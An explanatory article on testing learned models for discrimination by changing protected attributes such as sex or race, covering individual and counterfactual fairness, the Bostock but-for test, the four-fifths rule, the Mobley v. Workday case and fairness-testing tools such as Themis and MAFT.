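# Detecting discrimination in learned models by how much their outputs depend on protected attributes

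## What it means for a model's output to depend on a protected attribute

Lenders, insurers and employers score people with learned models, programs that fit their rules to records of past cases. If prejudice shaped those cases, the scores can repeat it. One way to look for discrimination in such a model is to change a characteristic on which the decision should not depend, such as race or sex, and measure how much the output changes. The method takes little computation and needs no record of who later repaid a loan or did well in a job. Deciding what a large change proves is harder and depends on a few definitions.

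Suppose a man with an income of $70,000 applies for a loan, and the lender's model gives him a 0.70 probability of approval. An auditor changes only the sex field, from "male" to "female", and runs the model again. The probability falls to 0.64, so the model's output depends on sex. Whether the model discriminated depends on whether a difference of six percentage points is too large, and on whether the second application describes the right woman to compare him with.

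### Protected attributes, proxies and two kinds of fairness

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which a decision should not depend. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes the list of protected attributes as given for each problem rather than deriving it mathematically.

Removing a protected attribute from the data seldom removes the information it carries, because other inputs can act as proxies. A proxy is an input that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples from lending, and uses "proxy capacity" for the extent to which someone could recreate the protected attribute from the input. Averages can hide this capacity. For example, a yes/no input might be 0 for everyone outside a group and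 1 for a few people inside it. The input reveals little about the group as a whole, but a 1 always means the person is in the group, and a flexible model can act on it. Sharma therefore looks for the single value or range of an input where group membership is most concentrated.

Several weak proxies can also combine into a stronger one. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) removed gender from 30,000 Taiwanese credit records and trained models to predict it from the remaining inputs. The best model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.65, meaning it would correctly rank a random man and a random woman 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The paper describes this as "high fidelity", but the signal is modest. Even a modest signal, though, is enough to shift a group's average score. Much of the signal came from age and marital status. Among the purely financial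 inputs, credit limit and the latest bill contributed the most.

Researchers use "fairness" in two senses. Group fairness requires that some statistic, such as the approval rate, be equal across groups. Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in what matters for the decision get similar outputs. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argued that equal rates can coexist with unfair treatment of individuals. In their example, a firm under audit interviews enough minority candidates but takes little care to invite the best ones, so its rates look acceptable even though it misses the strongest minority candidates. Rescoring one applicant with a different sex tests how the model treats individuals, so individual fairness is the natural standard to apply.

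### The Lipschitz condition and its distance

Dwork and colleagues turned "like people get like outputs" into an inequality. In the form that most later work uses, a model f is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and x′,

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here f(x) is the model's output for person x, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. The distance d(x, x′) measures how different two people are for the purpose of this decision. The positive constant L is the most the outputs may differ per unit of distance between people. A function with such a limit on its steepness is called Lipschitz, hence the name. The 2011 definition has no L because it includes the constant in d. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) writes L separately.

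Dwork and colleagues offer the total variation distance as a choice of D. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. The loan applicant's approval probability went from 0.70 to 0.64 and his refusal probability from 0.30 to 0.36, so D is half of 0.06 + 0.06, which is 0.06. With only two outcomes, D always equals the gap in approval probability.

The result then depends on d. The table shows the result for the same change of 0.06 at different distances between two applicants who differ only in sex.

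| Distance d | Constant L | Largest change allowed | A change of 0.06 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | a violation |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | a violation |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | a violation |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | allowed |

At distance 0, the right-hand side is 0 for any L, so even a change of 0.0001 in the output would be a violation. At distance 1, the output may change by as much as L. Only the product of L and d matters, so whoever chooses d also chooses the tolerance, which is the largest change still accepted.

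A badly chosen distance can make the condition useless. In the 2011 version, d runs from 0 to 1, and total variation never exceeds 1. If every man is at distance 1 from every woman, a lender could approve all the men, refuse all the women and still satisfy the inequality for every pair. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) observes that the definition shifts responsibility for fairness from the model to the distance, and that a compliant model can still discriminate if the distance uses protected attributes "directly or indirectly". A distance that leaves out race but includes ZIP code could allow racial discrimination in this way.

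Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator would impose the distance between individuals, or that a civil rights organisation would propose one, and that it would be public and open to revision. Maity and colleagues leave the choice to the auditor, who can ask an expert or learn the distance from data. In practice, few people have managed to produce one. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) describes learning the distance from observed data as ill-posed without further context, and attributes the slow uptake of individual fairness to this difficulty. A review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), gives much the same explanation.

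The auditor in the loan example avoided most of the difficulty with a swap test, which changes only the protected attribute, or a cue for it such as a name, and compares the two outputs. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, show how this test fits the wider definition. They give each input its own limit on how much two people may differ and still count as close. If the limit is infinite for the protected attribute and zero for everything else, the only close pairs are those that a swap produces.

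Benítez-Peña and colleagues likewise require that the output change by at most some ε when the attribute flips, and call this a special case of the Lipschitz condition. But their distance covers only the non-protected inputs, so the two applicants are at distance 0 and the Lipschitz condition permits no change. A tolerance of ε > 0 makes sense only if the applicants are ε/L apart. A change of 0.06 therefore proves a breach of individual fairness only to someone who agrees that the distance between the two applicants is below 0.06/L. Passing the test proves even less, because the Lipschitz condition covers every pair of people, including two women with near-identical finances and different postcodes, whom flipping the sex field never compares.

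### Leaving the attribute out, or changing everything it causes

The oldest remedy is to withhold the protected attribute from the model. Kusner and colleagues call this fairness through unawareness, and by this definition a model is fair as long as it does not explicitly use any protected attribute. Swapping the sex field in a person's record changes such a model's output by exactly 0, because the model does not receive that field. But the model may still reconstruct sex from proxies, which Dwork and colleagues call redundant encoding and list among the evils they want to prevent.

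Kusner and colleagues proposed a different standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires that the output would be the same if the person's protected attribute, and everything it causes, had been different. Strictly, the distribution of possible outputs must be the same. A small causal diagram shows where this standard differs from unawareness. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and U stands for whatever else determines income, such as training, hours and luck.

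```
   sex --------> income --------> loan score
    |              ^                  ^
    |              |                  |
    |              U                  |
    |                                 |
    +---------------------------------+
```

Sex can affect the score directly, if the model uses it as an input (the lower arrow), or through income. Suppose, for illustration, that being male adds $10,000 to a person's income, whatever their U. To calculate the counterfactual for the man who earns $70,000, we first infer his U from his income and sex. We then change his sex to female, keep U the same, and recompute everything downstream. As a woman he would have earned $60,000, so the model now scores the application with that income.

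One lender uses Model A, which divides an applicant's income by 100,000 and does not use sex. Another uses Model B, which also divides income by 100,000 but then subtracts 0.10 if the applicant is a man.

| | Man on $70,000 | Woman on $70,000 (income held fixed) | Woman on $60,000 (income recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Model A satisfies unawareness and passes the swap test, but fails counterfactual fairness by 0.10. Model B uses sex directly and fails the swap test by 0.10, but is counterfactually fair because its deduction for men cancels what being a man added to their income. If sex caused none of the other inputs, the last two columns would describe the same woman and the two tests would agree. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes this point with its own loan example, in which counterfactual fairness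 and individual fairness become indistinguishable if one ignores the causal links between inputs.

Kusner and colleagues derive the same reversal for car insurance. In their example, people of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to crash, while aggressive drivers both prefer red cars and crash more. In a linear version, a regression on car colour alone is unfair by their standard, but a regression on colour and race together is fair because the race term removes race's contribution to colour. Adding race does not always make a model fair, however. They show algebraically that regression on an input and race together also fails when that input itself affects the outcome, as income surely affects repayment.

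Kusner and colleagues also used real data on 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades from test scores and earlier grades. Leaving out race and sex brought the model closer to counterfactual fairness, but its predictions still shifted when they simulated the same students with a different race. Changing sex made little difference because sex barely affected the grades and test scores in their fitted causal model. The weak point of the whole approach is that the simulation assumes this causal model is correct. In the loan example, if being male added $5,000 instead of $10,000, the counterfactual woman would earn $65,000 and Model B would fail by 0.05. Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

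People can also disagree morally about which effects are acceptable, and better data would not settle that. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) splits the total effect of a protected attribute into a direct part and a part that travels through a mediator, an input such as income that the attribute influences. For Model A, the effect of being a man is 0 directly and +0.10 through income. For Model B, it is −0.10 directly and +0.10 through income, for a total of zero. Multerer and colleagues typically regard a direct effect as unacceptable and an effect through a mediator as possibly acceptable, and on that view Model B is the one with the problem. Kusner and colleagues also allow for such judgements. They consider it acceptable for a university to reject women more often because women apply to more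 competitive courses, if the choice of course was the applicants' own. For the lender, the question is whether lower pay for women is a wrong that a loan decision must not pass on, or simply a fact about who can repay.

### Four choices in every test

Any test that changes a protected attribute and measures the effect on the output requires four choices, and the loan applicant's 0.06 means little unless all four are stated.

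The tester must decide which input to change. In a table of applicants, the tester can change the sex field. If the model receives no such field, the tester has to change a cue, such as a first name, or a proxy, and the result then describes the model's response to that cue or proxy.

Measuring dependence also requires choosing what to hold fixed when the attribute changes. The plain swap holds every other input fixed, while counterfactual fairness holds fixed only what the attribute does not cause. Counterfactual fairness needs a causal diagram that nobody can fully verify. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) objects to the plain swap because flipping race while holding ZIP code constant may describe someone rarely or never found in the real population. That paper instead compares applicants with real, financially similar people from the other group, without claiming that the match is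 a true counterfactual.

Tests also differ in how they measure change. The auditor above used a difference in probability. If the lender approves everyone above a cutoff of 0.65, the same swap also changes the decision, which is called a flip, but with a cutoff of 0.50 it does not. An auditor testing many applicants can report the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Two flip rates are comparable only if the tests held the same things fixed. Multerer and colleagues, for example, recompute the mediators before they count flips, while a plain swap leaves them unchanged. Other tests use a derivative, the rate at which the output changes with the attribute.

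The last part of the definition is the tolerance, which is how much difference is allowed before it counts as bias. For models that output a decision, John and colleagues set the tolerance at zero, so a single changed decision counts as bias. For models that output a number, they allow a positive tolerance that depends on the scale of the output. Maity and colleagues measure how much worse a model's errors become when one person is replaced by a similar one. They let the auditor choose the limit, and take their own from the four-fifths rule in US labour law.

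## The "change one thing" test in discrimination law

Courts apply a version of the swap test to human decisions. The US Supreme Court described it in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII bars employers from firing, refusing to hire or otherwise discriminating against an individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six of the nine justices, read "because of" as requiring but-for causation, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without the cause. To test for this, he wrote, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

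An outcome can have several but-for causes. In Gorsuch's example, one driver runs a red light, another fails to signal a turn, and they crash. If avoiding either mistake would have prevented the crash, both mistakes are but-for causes. An employer therefore cannot escape liability just by naming some other factor that contributed to a firing.

### What the Court held fixed

Gerald Bostock had worked for Clayton County, Georgia, for a decade as a child welfare advocate when he joined a gay softball league. The county soon fired him for conduct "unbecoming" an employee. The Supreme Court decided his case with two others. A skydiving company had fired Donald Zarda days after he mentioned being gay, and a funeral home had fired Aimee Stephens after she wrote that she planned to live and work as a woman. For the appeal, the employers did not dispute that they had fired these people for being gay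 or transgender, but they denied that this was discrimination because of sex.

Gorsuch's test starts with a man whose employer fires him for being attracted to men. It then changes his sex and holds fixed his job, his performance and his attraction to men. The employer would keep a woman who was the same in these respects, so sex is a but-for cause of the firing. In Stephens's case, Gorsuch changed the sex identified at birth and held fixed that the employee now identifies as a woman.

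The answer depends on holding fixed that the employee is "attracted to men" rather than "attracted to the same sex". The table shows what an employer with a rule against gay employees does in each case.

| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | fired | kept |
| Woman | kept | fired |

Gorsuch compared the man and woman in the first column. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that those two differ in sexual orientation as well as sex, and that the two fired employees have only their orientation in common. Holding orientation fixed requires a diagonal comparison, between the gay man and the lesbian, and both were fired.

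Gorsuch answered this well with the example of an office party. An excellent employee introduces a manager to Susan, the employee's wife. If the company fires anyone it knows to be gay, whether it fires this employee depends entirely on whether the employee is a man or a woman, so the company cannot apply its rule without using sex. Alito's diagonal comparison changes both the employee's sex and the partner's sex, and the two changes cancel out, much as Model B's deduction for men cancelled out their higher income. An employer also can't defend itself by treating men and women equally badly. If an employer fires Hannah for not being feminine enough and Bob for not being masculine enough, Gorsuch counted two violations, because Title VII protects individuals rather than groups.

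The employers also argued that they could reject gay applicants without ever learning their sex. Applicants would tick a box to say they were gay, and someone else would remove any information that revealed their sex. Gorsuch replied with the example of a form that has a single box for anyone who is "either black or Catholic". An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it is basing hiring on race or religion, even without knowing which applies to whom. Withholding the protected attribute from the decision-maker is therefore not a complete defence.

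This reasoning does not cover ordinary proxies. Gorsuch distinguished traits that are "inextricably bound up with sex" from traits that only correlate with it. An employer can define and use income without mentioning sex, so a model that scores people on income alone passes the but-for test even if women score lower on average.

The test also applies to decisions rather than scores. If a swap lowered a job applicant's score from 0.70 to 0.64, as it did the loan applicant's, sex would be a but-for cause of a rejection only if the employer's cutoff lay between those scores. In 1991 Congress added an easier route, which lets a plaintiff win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", sometimes even when it did not change the outcome. Neither route sets a minimum size for the effect of sex on a score, so a change of 0.001 is enough under the but-for test if it moves someone across the cutoff.

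### Using sex directly: exceptions, but no tolerance

A model may depend on sex because sex helps predict an outcome. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), which Gorsuch relied on, an employer made women pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found a violation even though the average was accurate, because any individual woman might die as early as a man.

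The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result for insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 directive barred insurers from using sex to set individual premiums and benefits, but let member states permit proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court struck down this exception with effect from 21 December 2012. An insurer that charges a man €600 for a new car policy now breaks the rule if it would charge a woman with the same record €590 because of her sex, even though the difference is under 2%.

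The judges objected to the opt-out because it had no end date, so it could permanently defeat the directive's own aim of equal premiums. They did not find that men and women pose the same risks.

Several exceptions remain. Contracts signed before the deadline could keep their old prices. Guidelines from the European Commission let insurers keep using sex in internal calculations, such as how much money to hold in reserve, as long as individual premiums do not differ by sex. They also allow factors that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, if those factors predict risk in their own right. The ruling does not stop insurers from pricing by age. In the United States, Title VII lets an employer select by sex, religion or national origin where that is a genuine qualification reasonably necessary to the business, but it has no such exception for race. All of these exceptions depend on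 the purpose or setting rather than the size of the difference, so an auditor cannot use them to set a value for ε.

### The four-fifths rule

The law does have a numerical tolerance, but it applies to disparate-impact claims, and *Bostock* was a disparate-treatment case. Ogletree, an employment law firm, describes these as the two theories of discrimination under Title VII. Disparate treatment means that an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but falls more harshly on one group, and it can be unlawful without any intent.

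The threshold for disparate impact comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, an investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and screening software passes 120 of the men and 45 of the women. The pass rates are 60% and 45%, and their ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The software fails because this ratio is below 0.80. If it had passed three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the software would not have failed. The permitted gap here is 12 percentage points, but it would be 2 points if the software passed only 10% of the men.

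The rule is only a rough guide, and the Guidelines allow for small samples. If 6 of 10 men and 2 of 5 women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would make the two rates equal. A gap too small to violate the rule can still count against an employer if it is statistically and practically significant.

Failing the rule does not settle a case either. Hinckley Allen, another law firm, explains that a plaintiff must first show that a particular practice has an unequal effect. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with a less unequal effect.

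Maity and colleagues took the limit for their test of how a model treats similar individuals from this rule. In law, though, 0.80 applies to the ratio between groups' selection rates. It has no legal authority as a limit on how much one person's result may change when an auditor changes one field.

Even for groups, its authority weakened sharply in 2026. On June 9 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, answered a question from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. It concluded that the disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as currently interpreted and applied, and named the Guidelines as part of the problem. The Justice Department summarised the objection as being that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race themselves. The federal government's personnel office, OPM,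 then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31 according to the law firm NT Lakis. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, reported in August that the EEOC had proposed rescinding the Guidelines altogether, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* adds that the proposal went to the White House for review.

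Disparate-impact liability is still in force because it is part of the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that the June opinion lacks the force of law and that plaintiffs can still sue, though it expects defendants to raise the opinion's arguments in court. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the theory in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and Burrows argues that it should still matter in law whether the screen measures what the job requires. That seems right as a matter of evidence, since a plaintiff can count who passed a screen without knowing how it works, but would struggle to prove intent when a program makes the decision.

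### The Workday litigation

The best-known American test of these rules on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time. The plaintiffs allege that some rejections came within hours. The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed.

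In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim against Workday as a group, under a standard that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar". Lin saw the critical issue as whether the system "has a disparate impact on applicants over forty", as quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

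The ruling of June 22, 2026 decided which claims could continue, but not whether the software discriminates. Maatman, Brown and Underwood go through it claim by claim in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin kept the claims under California's employment discrimination law because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Lin also kept a disability claim based on proxies, which alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that treated Workday as an employer, both because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them.

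Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that in July Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal early on whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The plaintiffs asked for class certification on September 14. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported that on November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

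Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". This is the unawareness defence from the previous section. It answers a claim of intentional discrimination better than a claim about unequal results, which can arise entirely through proxies.

Workday also disputes causation in its November filings. It argues that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the employers' data contained no ages. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison resembles a but-for test in which the software changes, but it is weak because the employers, jobs and applicants differ too. Rejection is also the usual result. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using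 Workday's recruiting system made about one offer for every 13 applications in 2024, so rejections in both groups do little to show whether the feature raised the rejection rate for older or Black applicants.

### Can anyone change only race?

Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race. This example also shows why some scholars doubt that a swap test can isolate race. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann explained the problem in a 2019 article whose title refers to a television sketch in which Eddie Murphy goes out disguised as a white man. The disguise changes how everyone treats him, but he remains the same person. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the standard account of discrimination likewise treats race as something an investigator could add to or remove from an otherwise unchanged person.

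An auditor testing for racial discrimination against Mobley would need to construct a white version of him. If the auditor keeps Morehouse on the résumé, the applicant becomes a white Morehouse graduate, a rare person whom an employer might view quite differently. If the auditor substitutes another college, it has to be an equivalent one, and someone must decide whether that means equal in test scores, reputation or connections. Making that choice means deciding which parts of Mobley's record are merit and which are race, but the test was supposed to show whether the employer had drawn that line fairly.

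In a 2020 paper on fairness in machine learning, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. On their view, the difficulty of changing sex alone is not a measurement problem, so more data would not solve it. A chess piece is a bishop because of how it moves, so nobody can turn it into a rook while holding its moves fixed. Likewise, if being a woman in a given society partly means being expected to look after children, an auditor who changes "woman" to "man" and holds "parent of two" fixed also changes what "parent of two" means to an employer. The same objection applies to counterfactual fairness, because a causal diagram with an arrow from sex to income assumes that the two are separate.

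The usual reply is that an audit does not need to change anyone's race. James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that researchers should study the effect of a perceived characteristic, which an experimenter can change. For example, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave language models pairs of job applicants who were identical except for their first and last names. The reply works even better for a model with a sex field, because the auditor only has to replace one stored value with another.

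This reply concedes, though, that such an audit measures the effect of a name, and names can also suggest class or age. Calling the result racial discrimination requires knowing what the names mean to people, and researchers use that knowledge when they choose them. This is much of what Kohler-Hausmann wanted them to admit. The audit also covers only the cue that changed, so an employer who ignores names but marks down every Morehouse graduate would pass it. The reply therefore defends positive results better than negative ones. An employer whose decision changes with the name has something to explain, whichever account of race is right, but an employer whose decision stays the same may still be discriminating on something the auditor held fixed.

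### A failed swap test as evidence

A failed swap test is most useful in a disparate-treatment case. If an employer chose to give its model a sex field, and changing that field reverses the decision on the plaintiff's application, the test is direct evidence of but-for causation. Intent is also fairly easy to argue, because the employer built sex into its procedure, as the pension fund did in *Manhart*.

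The evidence is weaker if the model picked up sex from names or hobbies and nobody meant it to. The swap still shows causation, but *Bostock* requires intentional discrimination, and Gorsuch was writing about employers who knew what their rule was. A plaintiff must also show that the auditor tested the version and settings the employer used, and that the score affected the decision. Workday disputes the last point, arguing that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject.

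In a disparate-impact case, a swap test cannot replace selection rates, because it does not show how many people in each group were selected. It may help to explain a gap already found in those rates, or to find a less harmful alternative. Passing the test is not a defence to such a claim, since a model whose outputs do not change when sex is swapped can still fail the four-fifths rule by using proxies for sex.

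Changing an applicant's sex can also alter individual decisions without altering the overall selection rate. Suppose an auditor changes "male" to "female" on 1,000 applications, and 15 rejections become acceptances while 15 acceptances become rejections. The flip rate is 3%, but the directional gap, the net difference after opposite flips cancel, is zero. Comparing selection rates before and after the swap would therefore show no difference. Yet 15 of the rejected men would have been accepted as women, and under *Bostock* each could argue that his sex was a but-for cause of his rejection.

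## Swapping the attribute in lending and income models

A rejected applicant needs to show only that the decision on his own application would have changed, but a lender checking a model before using it needs to know how often changing sex or race would change the decision across all possible applications. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a program that estimates this frequency. Its main measure is the causal discrimination score, the share of possible inputs for which changing only the protected attribute changes the decision. If the attribute has more than two values, an input counts if any other value changes the decision.

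Nobody can run a model on every possible input, so Themis takes a sample. It fills in an application at random, giving every valid value of a field the same chance. It runs the model, then tries the other values of the protected attribute until the decision changes or the values run out. After r applications, of which a share p changed, the margin of error is

z · √(p(1 − p) / r)

where z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. Themis stops when this margin falls below a limit that the user has set. If p is near 11%, about 260 applications bring the margin down to five percentage points, but reaching one point takes about 6,500.

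Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 models trained on two public datasets. One contains US census records, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the other contains German credit records. Twelve of the models came from methods designed to prevent discrimination. One of these, a decision tree trained on the census data to avoid discriminating by gender, still changed its decision for 11.27% of inputs when gender changed. The gap between men's and women's rates of favourable decisions was only 0.52 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out. On the same measure as the 11.27% figure, the tree scored 38.40% for race, which it was not trained to protect. Many other models scored close to zero, including several built with no fairness method.

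The highest score was 98.1%, for a tree whose decision could change with either country of birth or race. That figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the census data contain dozens of countries and so gave each decision many chances to change. Galhotra and colleagues also prove that adding an attribute to the set can never lower the score. The smaller figures are rough too. They prove that the gap between groups cannot exceed the causal score, yet for one model they report a gender gap of 8.90% and a causal score of 7.20%, presumably because of sampling error.

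### A changed decision or a changed score

Later researchers call two such applications a discriminatory pair. In the definition that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, use, inputs x and x′ form a pair if all three of these conditions hold:

- x and x′ have the same value for every non-protected input
- x and x′ differ in at least one protected attribute
- D(x) ≠ D(x′), where D is the model's decision

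Another version compares scores instead of decisions. It keeps the first two conditions and replaces the last with

|f(x) − f(x′)| > ε

where f is the model's score and ε is the tolerance. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, use this version with ε = 0.05.

The two versions can give opposite results. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, and an auditor changes the recorded sex of two applicants.

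| Score before | Score after | Difference | Decision rule | Score rule, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | discrimination | allowed |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | allowed | discrimination |

The better rule depends on how the lender uses the score. If the lender uses it only to approve or refuse loans, the second applicant gets the same loan either way, while the first is refused one because of sex. If the score also sets the interest rate, the second applicant may pay far more over the life of the loan. An auditor who doesn't know how the lender will use the score should report the results of both rules.

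Whether either change breaches individual fairness still depends on the distance between the two versions of the applicant, as in any Lipschitz condition.

The tolerance of 0.05 has little justification. Akash and colleagues attribute it to *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022). But *Fairify* uses ε to limit how much two people's other inputs may differ, such as by five years of age, and requires both people to receive the same decision. Neither paper derives 0.05 from the harm that a change in score would do to an applicant.

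### Searching for pairs

One discriminatory pair is enough to show that a model breaks the rule, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model follows it, because the search may have missed a pair. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) reports that one dataset with 19 inputs allows 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different records. Checking them all at a million records a second would take about 130 years.

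Random sampling is inefficient when pairs are rare, so most newer methods steer towards places where they are likely. Wang and colleagues' method, MAFT, needs only the model's scores and works in two phases. The first looks for pairs in many different parts of the data:

1. Group the training records into four clusters of similar people, and draw starting records from each cluster in turn.
2. For each starting record, list every version that differs only in protected attributes, and run the model on all of them. If any decision differs, save the record.
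3. If none differs, pick the version whose score is furthest from the original's.
4. For both versions, increase each input slightly and measure how much the score changes. This estimates the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest.
5. Find the non-protected inputs that push both scores the same way, and move each of them one step towards the cutoff. Return to step 2, up to ten times.

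The second phase searches for more pairs near each saved pair. It changes one non-protected input, usually one with little influence on the score, by a single step and checks whether the new record also belongs to a pair. Wang and colleagues repeated this up to 1,000 times for each saved record.

Much of the method's success comes from moving towards the cutoff. The loan applicant who scored 0.70 as a man and 0.64 as a woman is above a cutoff of 0.5 either way, so changing his sex does not change the decision. But if a search lowers the income on both versions until they score 0.53 and 0.47, the decision flips. If the other inputs can vary freely enough, even a small dependence on sex will produce a flip somewhere. Finding one such pair therefore proves that the model uses sex, but gives little indication of how much.

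Across 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, MAFT found almost 15 times as many discriminatory records as Aequitas, an older method that also works without access to the model's internals. It found about as many as EIDIG, which needs that access. These totals are useful for comparing search methods on the same model, but they are a poor measure of how much a model discriminates, because the search concentrates on areas where it has already found discriminatory records. An auditor who wants to estimate the rate of discrimination needs a sample like the one Themis draws.

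### Impossible applicants and missing attributes

A search that can set every field freely may generate profiles of people who do not exist. One of Biswas and Rajan's counterexamples is an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Latent Imitator* that other methods may produce unrealistic cases, such as a loan to a 10-year-old, and so misjudge how fair a model is in practice.

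Xiao and colleagues' solution uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces synthetic records and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the first model can turn a list of random numbers into a plausible record. They run the model under test on many such records and fit a simple boundary between the lists that lead to approval and those that lead to refusal. They then move new lists to that boundary and check the records generated there and just to either side for discriminatory pairs. On average, this method found 9.42 times as many discriminatory records as earlier methods, and the records resembled the real data about 20% more closely. The comparison with real data covers patterns across the whole dataset, such as how often values occur and which ones occur together, so it can miss a few records that describe impossible people.

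An impossible pair proves that the model's formula uses the protected attribute, but not that anyone was denied a loan because of it. A lender deciding whether to use a model gets better evidence from pairs that resemble its actual customers. Galhotra and colleagues provide a separate "apparent" score for this, which uses only a chosen set of realistic inputs. However, that set may miss discrimination against unusual future applicants.

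The swap can also create a contradictory record. The census data list some people's family relationship as "husband", so changing only their sex produces a female husband. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, also change "husband" to "wife". This makes the record coherent but gives up the plain swap's main advantage, that only one input changes. If the decision flips, the cause may be the change to "wife" rather than the change of sex.

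A more serious problem is that a model automatically passes every plain swap if it never receives the protected attribute. Updating other inputs also helps here. *Fairness Invariants* tests a small hiring program that receives only an applicant's college rank, where a lower number is better, and years of experience. It hires anyone whose college ranks 5 or better, and anyone else whose experience minus rank is above −5. A separate program generates the applicants and adds 5 to the college rank of one ethnic group. An applicant from the other group with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16 gets 13 − 16 = −3, so the program hires them. With the other ethnicity, the same applicant's college would rank 21, and the program would reject them because 13 − 21 = −8. Changing ethnicity and updating the rank reversed the decision for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants (7.5%), while a plain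 swap would have reversed none.

The simulation works because its designers specified exactly how ethnicity affects college rank. With real applicants, someone would have to estimate that effect. Du and Chen take one step toward this by using the training data to find the non-protected input that the protected attribute appears to influence most. They then let the two members of a pair differ in that input as well, so a pair might differ in both age and marital status. This improved the results of existing search methods in 1,209 of 1,296 experiments. But a model that ignores age and uses marital status could now fail a test for age discrimination. Whether it should fail depends on whether the lender or the law considers marital status a legitimate basis for the decision.

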